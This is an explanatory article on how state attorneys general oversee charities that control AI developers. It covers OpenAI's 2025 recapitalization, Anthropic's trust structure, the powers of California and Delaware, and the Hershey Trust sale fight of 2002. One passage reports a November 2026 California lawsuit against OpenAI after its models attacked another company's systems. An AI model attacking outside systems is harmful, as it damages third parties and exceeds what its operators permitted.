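# State attorneys general as overseers of nonprofit-controlled AI developers

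## Why does a state attorney general oversee an AI developer at all?

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, is a business controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models. In the United States, the officials mainly responsible for keeping charities to their purposes are state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the fifty states, most of whom are elected by popular vote. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee OpenAI, Delaware's because the founders incorporated the nonprofit there and California's because it operates and holds property there. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, finished a review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Her office, the Delaware Department of Justice, said in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*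 (2025) that her role is to represent the beneficiaries of nonprofit entities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

The phrase sounds grand, but it follows from an old and fairly dry rule about who may take a charity to court.

### A charity has no owners

A charity is an organisation whose property must serve a public purpose, such as relieving poverty or advancing science. It may charge for what it does, pay salaries and even own a business, but it may not distribute its surplus to private people as profit. Lawyers call property under this restriction charitable assets. The restriction still applies when a charity closes, so any remaining property goes to another charitable purpose. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, used the term when he ended his review of OpenAI, saying in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office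 had won concessions to ensure those assets are used for "their intended purpose". A charity has no shareholders, and its donors do not own it, since they ordinarily give up any claim to the money they donate.

Owners matter because company law lets them, and hardly anyone else, hold directors to account. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the rival AI developer Anthropic described the usual arrangement, in which the rights to elect, remove and sue directors "belong exclusively to the stockholders". Stockholders who dislike the board can vote against it or sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls until somebody finds it worthwhile to buy the company and replace the directors. Delaware law also lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect the company's books, and many lawsuits begin this way. Directors are unlikely to sue themselves for harming the company, so a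 stockholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

The checks that shareholders have on a company's board do not work against the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Its directors choose their own successors, so they cannot be voted out. The foundation has no shares, so they don't face a falling share price or a hostile takeover. Anyone can read a charity's annual tax return, but members of the public cannot demand its minutes or contracts. A court will normally dismiss an outsider's suit for lack of standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, because an interest in OpenAI's mission that everyone shares does not give one person a stake of their own for the court to protect. There are narrow exceptions, such as a fellow director, who can sometimes sue.

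The Foundation came out of the 2025 restructuring with a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in *Our structure*. If the directors of an ordinary company gave away half that much, its stockholders would sue within days. If the Foundation's directors had settled for half, the loss would have fallen on the charity's purpose, and so a little on everyone, but no private person could have gone to court over it. No charity has owners who can sue, but this seldom matters much at a soup kitchen, where few people stand to gain from the directors' mistakes. A charity that controls a valuable company deals constantly with managers and investors who stand to gain from such mistakes.

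### How the job came to attorneys general

English courts faced this problem centuries ago in the law of trusts. A nephew who was left money in trust could sue a dishonest trustee, but when a will left money to the poor of a parish, no particular poor person had a right to any of it, so the trustee could keep the income without being sued. The courts therefore treated the Crown as the protector of those who could not protect themselves, a doctrine called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country") that also covered children and people of unsound mind. The monarch's lawyer, the attorney general, brought the charity cases in the Court of Chancery, which could remove trustees and make them repay what they had taken.

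American states took over the Crown's role after independence, but in 1819 the US Supreme Court refused to uphold a Virginian's bequest to a Baptist association, partly because it traced the power to enforce such gifts to an English statute of 1601 that Virginia had repealed. The Court changed its position in 1844, after scholars had found Chancery records showing that English judges enforced charities before 1601. It upheld the Philadelphia merchant Stephen Girard's bequest for a school for orphans, which his relatives had challenged. In 1890 it described *parens patriae* as inherent in the supreme power of every state. By then England had given much of the supervision of charities to a specialist Charity Commission, while most American states left it with the attorney general.

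The doctrine developed for trusts, but states also apply it to nonprofit corporations, the form OpenAI's founders chose. An attorney general can investigate such a corporation and sue its directors, which makes the office an imperfect substitute for the owners a nonprofit lacks. Unlike a stockholder who sues directors to protect an investment, an attorney general has no money at stake, and a citizen who thinks the office is neglecting a charity generally cannot force it to act.

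### OpenAI's structure in three steps

OpenAI began in 2015 solely as a charity, a Delaware nonprofit corporation with donors but no investors. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company roughly defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

In 2019, OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. This arrangement is usually called "capped-profit".

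On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed what it calls the recapitalization. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. When announcing the plan, OpenAI (2025) described a PBC as a company that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". Ordinary shares also replaced the capped ones. In a statement that appears in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI argued that caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did with many companies competing. An earlier version of the plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The final version kept that oversight, on conditions that OpenAI agreed with the two attorneys general.

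| Who | Share of OpenAI Group at closing, October 2025 | Say over OpenAI Group's board | Say over the Foundation's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, plus a warrant that could bring more | Appoints all directors and can replace them at any time | Its directors choose their successors |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Appoints no one | None |
| Current and former employees, other investors | 47% | Appoint no one | None |
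| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None | None directly | Can investigate and sue on the public's behalf |

At closing, Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did but could not appoint a single director. The Foundation's control comes from a separate kind of share, the Class N stock, and doesn't depend on the size of its financial stake. Bracy (2026), writing with Orson Aguilar for a coalition of nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups critical of OpenAI, pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still control the board. So the charity holds two assets for the public's benefit, a very valuable stake and the power to decide who runs the company. Bankers can value the stake, but nobody has a good way to value the control, and a board could let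 that control weaken for years without any entry in the accounts.

OpenAI Group's stockholders have the ordinary rights to sell their shares and sue the company's directors, but they cannot remove the Foundation's directors. Most of them probably would not want a stricter guardian of the mission if strictness cost them money. The recapitalization also did little to separate the charity from the company. At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation's board was mostly supervising its own members. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee.

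### Which developers the power reaches

An attorney general's power over charities applies where there is charitable property, and few leading AI developers hold any. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Meta develops its models in-house. Both Alphabet and Meta have stockholders, and no charity controls either one.

The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research lab that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is a nonprofit with no subsidiary whose investors expect a return. Washington State's attorney general supervises it much like any other research charity. OpenAI is harder to supervise. The attorneys general have direct authority over the Foundation, but the models, the staff and nearly all the revenue are in a company beneath it, whose other owners invested to make a profit.

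Anthropic is the most confusing case because it looks so much like OpenAI on paper. Both are Delaware PBCs, and each has a separate body with a public mission that chooses directors.

PBC status does not make a company a charity. Its owners may take its profits, and the public has no claim on its property. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, lists what its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over a failure to strike that balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Experts consulted for *Anthropic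 promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought the company had wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to run a public square, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders. A public benefit charter is meant to protect directors who want to do the right thing in that position, but it gives the public no way to make them do it.

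Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". Its remedy was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds special Class T shares, which carry no economic rights but let the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. In early October 2026, before the share offering, that majority was four seats out of seven, one of them vacant, according to loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

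### Is Anthropic's trust a charity?

The evidence is fairly strong that the trust is not charitable. If it were, Delaware's attorney general would oversee it much as she oversees the OpenAI Foundation.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's outside counsel, called it a "purpose trust" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees manage such a trust to achieve a purpose, not for particular beneficiaries. They cited section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code as the legal basis. That section is headed "Trust for other noncharitable purposes" in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which amended it in August 2025.

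The section's heading does not quite settle whether the trust is charitable. The text validates a trust for a declared purpose even though it "might not be deemed to be for charitable purposes", which leaves a little room to argue that a trust for the benefit of humanity is charitable whatever its drafters called it. Two facts weigh against this argument. Anthropic says the trustees must ensure that the company balances its stockholders' financial interests with its other aims, whereas a charitable trust must ordinarily have only charitable purposes. The Class T stock also has no economic rights, so the trust holds no fortune of the kind that attorneys general usually step in to protect.

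Section 3556 largely lets the people who write such a trust choose who may enforce it. They can name an "enforcer" and give that person the exclusive right to sue. If no enforcer is willing and able to act, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business and trusts court, appoints one. Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, a person may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer only if their interest in the purpose is "other than a general public interest". An attorney general represents the general public interest, and the section gives that office no role. According to Morley and colleagues, the enforcers under the 2023 terms were Anthropic itself and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, as loops complained, so outsiders could not check whether those terms had changed.

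Anthropic's trustees ultimately answer to its owners. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues described as a failsafe to protect the stockholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the 2026 filing to mean that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter argue in a paper that this is the better design, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee.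 Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel, which the directors had set out to prevent. Fried worries that guardians who are hard to remove will hurt both the business and their own cause. He regards OpenAI's Foundation as hardly more constrained than the board that dismissed the chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 and then took him back. He expects Anthropic's trustees to back off before investors feel driven to remove them.

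He may well be right about how the trustees will behave. But the same example shows the risk of giving owners the last word, since Unilever, the owner, overrode the mission. Anthropic's stockholders can restrain trustees who go too far. If the trustees do too little, only the stockholders and the company are known to have the right to enforce the trust, and they would profit from not enforcing it, whereas at OpenAI an attorney general can step in.

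Anthropic is still subject to the laws that apply to every business. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after its models attacked another company's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. The statutes on its first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and a state could bring the same claims against a developer not controlled by a charity.

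## What can an attorney general order a charity to do?

An attorney general can order little without a judge. The office can make a charity answer questions and hand over documents, and in California it can also require annual reports and suspend a charity that breaks the rules. It has to persuade a court before it can block a transaction, remove a director or recover money. Charities often settle before the office sues, so much of its influence comes from the threat of a lawsuit.

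California has written most of its attorney general's powers over charities into statutes, while Delaware relies mainly on common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. California's principal statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act (Supervision Act), which begins at section 12580 of the state's Government Code. Section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets, and preserves the office's common-law powers. The state's Corporations Code adds detailed rules for nonprofit directors.

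The two codes differ in whom they cover, which matters for OpenAI. The Supervision Act applies to "charitable corporations", and section 12582.1 of the Government Code defines these to include a "foreign" corporation, meaning one incorporated outside California, that does business or holds property in the state for charitable purposes. The act therefore covers a Delaware charity run from San Francisco. It is disputed whether the Corporations Code's rules for directors also cover such a charity.

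### What the office can do alone

A charity usually first deals with the attorney general's office when it registers. The California Code of Regulations' *Registration, Reporting, and General Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers* requires a charity to file its founding documents with a $50 fee, then send a renewal form and its federal tax return every year. The charity signs these reports under penalty of perjury, and the office can demand more detail. Even a charity with revenue above $500 million pays only $1,200 a year.

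The office learns from these reports what has already happened. OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary in March 2019. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers wrote to Bonta, says that OpenAI reported the change to his office and cites a filing dated 30 November 2020, about 20 months after the announcement.

A charity must be in good standing with the registry to operate or raise money in California. The attorney general can suspend or revoke a registration, subject to the charity's right to a hearing, and can issue cease and desist orders under section 336 of the California Code of Regulations. The attorney general can also direct a suspended charity to send some or all of its assets to another charity or into a blocked bank account, a rule that Nonprofit Quarterly's *Are California's New Regulations the Beginning of an Ominous Trend* criticized.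 Directors who spend the charity's money during a suspension without the attorney general's written approval may have to repay it themselves.

Suspension is the closest an attorney general comes to giving a charity orders without a judge. It makes sense for a sham fundraiser whose bank account is emptying, but it would be an odd way to supervise a foundation whose main asset is control of a working company, because it would stop the foundation from acting just when someone needed to oversee that company.

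Section 5913 of the Corporations Code requires a charity to notify the attorney general 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside the ordinary course of its activities. The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets the threshold at 75% of the charity's assets, by either book value or market value, and treats linked deals as one so that a board can't avoid the threshold by splitting a sale. Section 328 of those regulations requires the notice to include every fact that would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to go ahead, including any opposition the charity expects. If an insider may benefit, the charity must also describe the alternatives its board considered and why it rejected them.

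Notice gives the attorney general 20 days to negotiate or to ask a court to stop the deal, but not a veto. Hospitals are the main exception. Section 5920 of the Corporations Code requires a nonprofit that controls a health facility to obtain the attorney general's written consent before transferring a material part of its assets to another nonprofit, and section 5914 covers transfers to for-profit buyers. In 2025, when petitioners compared OpenAI's restructuring to the hospital and health-insurer conversions of the 1990s, OpenAI's lawyers replied that those cases had rested on statutes written for health care.

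A California charity can also ask the attorney general to approve in advance a deal in which a director has a financial interest. The office tries to respond within 60 days and may approve, disapprove or decline to comment. Approval protects the deal from later challenge under the self-dealing rules. The office's disapproval does not forbid the deal unless it is a loan to a director or officer, which generally requires the attorney general's approval.

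If the office suspects a problem, it can investigate without first proving that anyone broke the law. Section 12588 of the Government Code lets it examine a charity's transactions and relationships to find out whether the charity is carrying out its purposes. It can require a charity's agents, or any other person or corporation, to give information under oath and produce records. That wording is broad enough to cover a subsidiary, a bank or a business partner. A person who refuses faces a court order to comply. Separately, section 5250 of the Corporations Code lets the attorney general examine California charities at any time, and section 7240 does the same for other nonprofits, such as clubs, that hold charitable assets.

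Most serious investigations of solvent charities end in an agreement. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites sections 12582.1 and 12588 as authority over an out-of-state nonprofit. In return for Attorney General Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalization, OpenAI accepted duties that the statutes would not clearly have imposed, such as giving 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control of OpenAI Group. It also agreed to pay for outside experts to review such transactions. An agreement can suit a particular charity better than any statute, but if the charity breaks it, the attorney general must go to court to enforce it. A charity that disobeys a court order risks punishment for contempt.

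### What only a judge can order

An attorney general can sue for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code also lets a court award damages or otherwise correct a breach of charitable trust. The charity's directors and relators can bring such a suit too. A relator is a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue in the office's name.

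Undoing a signed contract is harder. Every party must be before the court, and the judge cannot cancel the contract if one of them paid or performed in good faith without actual notice of the charity's restrictions. An investor who has read the charity's published mission will have trouble claiming not to have known about it. Still, the longer an attorney general waits, the more money other people will have spent relying on the deal, and the less willing a judge will be to undo it.

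California courts can also remove directors. *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), a unanimous California Supreme Court decision, lists the grounds in section 5223 of the Corporations Code: fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or discretion, or breach of a director's statutory duties. The court can also bar a removed director from re-election for a time. Removal may be the most powerful remedy when a charity controls a company, because the charity's board chooses the company's directors. The statute does not expressly let the attorney general name the replacement.

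When a charity's purpose has become impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect its property to a similar purpose. This is called cy pres. Under section 12591 of California's Government Code, a court cannot change or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. A court can also dissolve a charity and send its remaining assets to another one.

Section 12596 of the Government Code generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue. If the attorney general wins, the charity and any individual defendants pay the office's reasonable legal fees and expert costs. A charity can recover its own costs only if the judge finds the suit frivolous or brought in bad faith.

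| Measure | Who decides in California | Does California's rule cover a charity incorporated elsewhere? | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and annual reports | The office | Yes | No general register of charities |
| Notice before disposing of nearly all assets | The charity gives notice; the office has no veto | Disputed | No general equivalent |
| Documents and sworn testimony | The office, with a court to enforce its demand | Yes | General subpoena power |
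| Injunction or repayment | A judge | Yes, but which state's law defines directors' duties is disputed | Court of Chancery |
| Removal of directors | A judge | Disputed | Court of Chancery, on less certain authority |
| Cy pres | A judge, with the attorney general as a party | Yes, for charitable trust property in California | Court of Chancery |
| Dissolution | A judge | No | Court of Chancery can revoke the charter |

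### Delaware's shorter rulebook

Delaware's attorney general has no similar set of charity statutes. Her authority comes mainly from the *parens patriae* doctrine and the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction over trusts and fiduciaries (people, such as directors, who must act for another's benefit). The court's judges sit without juries and can order whatever remedy seems fair, including an injunction, the cancellation of a contract or repayment by a disloyal director.

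A few statutes give Delaware's attorney general relevant powers. One lets her subpoena witnesses and evidence in matters of public peace, safety and justice. Another, section 284 of the state's corporation law, lets her ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter if it has abused its powers. Only the state that created a corporation can revoke its charter, so California's attorney general could not do this to the OpenAI Foundation. But if a charity that controls a leading AI company were closed, someone else would have to decide who controls the company, and an attorney general seems unlikely to start there.

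Removing a director is less straightforward in Delaware than in California. The state's removal statute requires an earlier conviction or a judgment that the director breached the duty of loyalty, and it mentions applications by the corporation and its stockholders, not by the attorney general. The attorney general would probably have to rely on the court's broader power over charities. This has some precedent, since the Court of Chancery appointed new trustees for the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 1984 after litigation involving the attorney general.

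A judge can fit common-law powers to an arrangement no legislature anticipated, and a charity's control of an AI developer is surely one. But Delaware has no register of charities and no general duty to give notice, so the attorney general's office gets no regular information and may first hear of a transaction from a newspaper or the charity's own lawyers.

### What directors owe to a mission

All these remedies depend on showing wrongdoing, which for directors usually means a breach of the duty of care or the duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and decide as a sensible person in their position would, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own.

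A charity's directors have to serve its purpose, whereas a company's directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, most of whom want it to become more valuable. In the California memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the foundation's directors owe duties to the foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, and that they must act with loyalty and care and further the mission. Lawyers sometimes call the obligation to follow the mission a duty of obedience.

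A charity's obligation to pursue its mission is difficult to enforce. A foundation's board might have to decide whether its company should release a new model in March or test it for three more months. A mission to benefit humanity could support either choice, since an early release might speed up medical research and a delay might prevent an accident. If the directors read the safety reports, asked sensible questions and had nothing personal to gain, a court will almost certainly not overturn their decision, even if it turns out badly.

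Courts' deference to directors' decisions is called the business judgment rule. Judges know less than directors about running an organisation, and they see each decision only after its results are known. If every honest mistake led to a lawsuit, few capable people would serve on boards. The case for deference is weaker for a charity, whose beneficiaries cannot vote the board out. Courts defer to charity boards anyway, partly because judges and attorneys general would otherwise end up running the charities.

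Under section 5231 of the California Corporations Code (2009), a director who acts in good faith and with reasonable care is not liable even for decisions that "exceed or defeat" the charity's purpose. An attorney general might still get an injunction against such a decision, but the director would not have to pay for the decision.

Courts defer much less to directors who have a personal stake in a decision. They usually defer because they presume that directors are trying to do what is best for the organisation, and a director on both sides of a contract may not be. In the classic Delaware case, the directors must then prove that the deal was fair in both price and process, and the challenger no longer has to prove that it was foolish.

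The boundary between the duties of care and loyalty has blurred over time. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts influential summaries of American law, observed in *Tentative Draft No 1* (2022) that the duty of loyalty was once mainly about self-dealing, but some states have extended it. The duty to oversee the organisation now has elements of both care and loyalty. Under Delaware decisions, directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings can be disloyal even if they gain nothing. This rule might one day support a case against a board that ignored evidence of a dangerous model, although the attorney general would have to prove bad faith, which board minutes seldom record.

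An attorney general who thinks a board has drifted from its mission has good reason to look for a conflict of interest. But section 5234 of the Corporations Code applies a milder test when a director merely sits on the boards of both parties to a contract. The contract stands if the board knew the facts and approved it in good faith without needing that director's vote, or if it was just and reasonable. If the director owned shares in the other party, the stricter rule on self-dealing would normally apply.

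### Which state's law applies?

Delaware and California can both investigate a Delaware charity based in San Francisco. They may disagree about which state's law defines its directors' duties.

Delaware's claim rests on the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal relations, including its directors' duties to it. The doctrine spares directors from having to follow several sets of rules at once. California's claim rests on the charity's property and activity in the state. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Foreign Corporations and the Application of California Nonprofit Laws* quotes a California appeals court's 1978 view that decisions made in the state about running a charity "should not escape the scrutiny of California law" merely because its founders incorporated elsewhere. According to the blog, California judges are more willing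 to apply their own law when a charity has fewer ties to its state of incorporation.

The California attorney general's office maintains that nonprofits from other states that do business in California must follow all of the state's law for public benefit nonprofits, including its rule on self-dealing and its requirement that paid insiders and their relatives fill no more than 49% of board seats. The office relies on section 6910 of the Corporations Code, which requires such nonprofits to comply with the state's general chapter on foreign corporations "except as to matters specifically otherwise provided for in this part". It reads that exception as making all the nonprofit rules apply to them.

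That reading looks strained, because the rules on self-dealing, removal and asset sales apply to a "corporation", which section 5046 defines as a public benefit corporation. Section 5060 defines that as one organised under, or made subject to, California's own nonprofit law. (This is different from the for-profit PBC that OpenAI Group became.) Section 6910 also excludes nonprofits from section 2115, which applies California governance rules to some out-of-state companies that do most of their business there. That exclusion would have been odd if legislators had wanted to treat foreign nonprofits like local ones. And the chapter that section 6910 does apply includes a provision under which breaches of duty by directors of foreign corporations are judged by the law of the state of incorporation.

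The Supervision Act gives California a much stronger legal basis. Its definition plainly includes foreign charities, and the attorney general can investigate and sue them whichever state's law sets the directors' duties. The location of the property is still open to dispute. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers described the nonprofit's charitable assets as principally its equity stakes in the business, and Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware corporation as located in Delaware for most purposes in Delaware courts.

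OpenAI's lawyers did not make that argument. They were answering a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta in April and argued, among other things, that the internal affairs doctrine did not apply. The lawyers declined to debate the doctrine, the choice between the two states' laws or the scope of Bonta's authority, calling these questions "not profitably addressed in the current posture of productive cooperation". This left OpenAI free to contest all of them if the cooperation ended.

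The memorandum signed that October settled only part of the disagreement. OpenAI agreed that the foundation holds charitable assets in California and that the San Francisco Superior Court will hear disputes under the memorandum. California accepted wording under which Delaware law defines the directors' duties. Bonta reserved all his rights, so a later suit over something outside the memorandum could reopen the disagreement.

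### One contract under two laws

A hypothetical foundation has nine directors, one of whom owns 30% of a data-centre company. The foundation signs a $50 million contract with the company, although a competitor would have done the same work for $40 million. The director discloses the stake and leaves the room, and the other eight approve the contract unanimously and in good faith, without asking for a second bid.

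If the foundation is a California corporation, section 5233 of the Corporations Code governs the deal. The vote was sufficient, since the statute requires approval by a majority of all nine directors, not counting the conflicted one's vote, and eight approved. But the deal fails two other requirements, that the contract be fair to the foundation and that the board either have looked reasonably hard for a better arrangement or be able to show that none was available.

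The attorney general might learn of the contract from the foundation's annual federal tax return, which covers business with insiders, and could then demand the minutes and question the directors. If the conflicted director refused to settle, a judge could order that director to hand over any profit and compensate the foundation, taking into account whether the director had acted in good faith. The judge would hold the other eight directors to the more forgiving standard of ordinary care. The contract might also be cancelled, since the company would struggle to claim that it didn't know about its own part-owner's position.

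Under section 5233 and the regulations, filing a full notice of the transaction with the attorney general would have started a two-year limit on suits over it. Without a notice, the attorney general has ten years, so a board with nothing to hide has good reason to file. Section 12596 also gives the office ten years for suits under the nonprofit code generally, so it is somewhat unclear how the two limits fit together.

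If the foundation is a Delaware corporation, the eight votes may be enough. The state's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that corporate rules, rather than the stricter rules for trustees, govern conflicted transactions by a charity's directors. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which legislators rewrote in 2025, protects such a transaction if a majority of the disinterested directors approved it knowing the material facts, in good faith and without gross negligence. A board that skipped the proper vote can still defend the transaction by showing that it was fair. It is less clear whether Section 144 protects directors against an attorney general suing for a charity, because the legislators were thinking mainly of stockholder suits. If it does, her best argument would be that the board was grossly negligent in spending $50 million without seeking a second bid, which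 is much harder to prove than that the price was too high.

If the foundation were incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco, as OpenAI's is, either state's attorney general could investigate, and each would probably find the same emails and missing bid. California's attorney general would argue that section 5233 applies and ask for the $10 million back. The directors would answer that Delaware law governs and that they followed it. The judge would have to decide which state's law applies before deciding whether anyone owed the foundation anything.

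## What did Pennsylvania's attorney general do about the Hershey Trust?

In the summer of 2002 the trustees of a Pennsylvania charity put the Hershey chocolate company up for sale. They called off the sale eight weeks later, after the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, took them to court. This is probably the best-documented case of an attorney general intervening in a charity that controls a large business. It is an awkward example for anyone who hopes to rely on the office, because Fisher mainly objected that a sale would hurt the town of Hershey, while the charity existed to educate poor children.

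### A school that owned a chocolate company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine, who had no children, signed a deed of trust in 1909 for a boarding school in Derry Township, Pennsylvania, where he was building a town around his chocolate factory. The law professors Klick and Sitkoff describe its terms in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). The school was to take "poor, healthy, white, male orphans" aged four to eight, feed and house them, and teach them a trade. Boys from the three nearest counties had priority, followed by other Pennsylvanians and then boys from the rest of the country. Later amendments opened the school to girls, children of every race, and children whose living parents did not look after them adequately.

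In 1918, three years after Catherine's death, Hershey gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including company stock then worth $60 million. The trustee was the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also managed the school. Hershey later left the shares of the trust company to the school trust, so the charity owned its trustee and no outsider could vote the directors out.

By 2002 the trust held about 31% of Hershey's common shares but 77% of the votes, because most of its shares were in a class with extra voting rights. The trust was worth $5.8 billion, 57% of it in Hershey stock, and the school had about 1,300 pupils.

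The school did not need most of this money. The deed let it spend only the trust's income, not the capital, and the income had exceeded its costs in almost every year. In the 1960s the trust used cy pres to build a hospital. In 1999 it applied to the court again, to fund an institute that would study the problems of needy children, and argued that its accumulated income of $750 million was more than the school would ever use. The judge refused because the Hersheys had not intended such an institute. This history appears in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), the appeals court's ruling on the sale, with the trial judge's opinion attached.

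### Eight weeks in 2002

The collapse of Enron in late 2001 had made the trustees nervous about keeping so much money in one company. At meetings that December, Fisher's own office reportedly urged them to diversify. On 25 July 2002 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell the controlling stake. The trust confirmed the story the same day, saying in a statement quoted by Education Week (2002) that it had a responsibility to "diversify and protect the assets of the trust". Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

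Residents of the town expected a buyer to close factories, so they organised a "Derail the Sale" campaign with rallies and yard signs. Six former trustees opposed the sale, as did the school's alumni association, which had been accusing the trustees of mismanagement for years. Fisher was the Republican candidate for governor in that November's election, and he and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, also opposed the sale.

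On 6 August Fisher met several trustees and asked them to diversify another way. They considered this for a day, then continued to pursue a sale. On 12 August he petitioned the Orphans' Court of Dauphin County, the trial court that oversees trusts there, to order the trustees to explain why a sale should not need the court's approval. Judge Warren Morgan issued that order a week later. The trustees could still have signed a contract while the court considered the matter, so on 23 August Fisher also asked for an injunction.

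Morgan heard the request on 3 September while people protested outside. Fisher's main witness, former Hershey chief executive Richard Zimmerman, predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and might start with the main plant, which was almost a hundred years old. The trustees' investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's, but admitted on cross-examination that he had never known the school to be short of money.

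Morgan granted the injunction the next day, 23 days after Fisher's first petition. It barred the trustees from entering into any agreement, or even an "understanding", that could commit them to a sale. To get a temporary order, Fisher had to show only that serious harm was likely and that the case raised substantial legal questions, not that the trustees had broken the law. In a statement reported in PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*, he said everyone needed to take "a hard look" at how a sale would affect "the Hershey community".

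The trustees appealed, and most of the legal experts newspapers consulted expected them to win. Meanwhile, the auction continued. By the 14 September deadline, the chewing-gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered $10.5 billion, about $75 a share.

The 17 trustees met at a hotel in Valley Forge on 17 September. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at home. After ten hours, shortly before midnight, they voted 10 to 7 to reject every bid. The next day the shares fell from $73.81 to $65.00, and the appeals court upheld the injunction by four votes to one, though the ruling mattered little after the trustees' vote.

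On 16 October Morgan dissolved the injunction because there was no longer a sale to stop. He ordered the trustees to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" if they intended to sell control again, and criticised the board as too large and too "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve". In November Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Their four replacements came from central Pennsylvania. By then Fisher had lost the election by almost ten points. He had claimed in television advertisements during the campaign to have saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs. President George W. Bush made him a federal appeals judge the following year.

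### Did harm to the town count?

The trustees argued that the deed gave them "full power and authority" to invest and devoted the trust's income exclusively to the school. It did not require them to keep the company or to look after its workers. They said that a trustee must serve only the beneficiary's interests, and that prudence required them to diversify.

Diversification can reduce risk without lowering expected return. Suppose ten companies have the same expected return and the same risk, and their returns are independent. An investor who divides money equally among them can expect the same return as from any one of them, with a tenth of the variance. American trust law generally treats diversification as part of a trustee's duty for this reason. The Hershey trust was taking the extra risk of a concentrated holding without a higher expected return.

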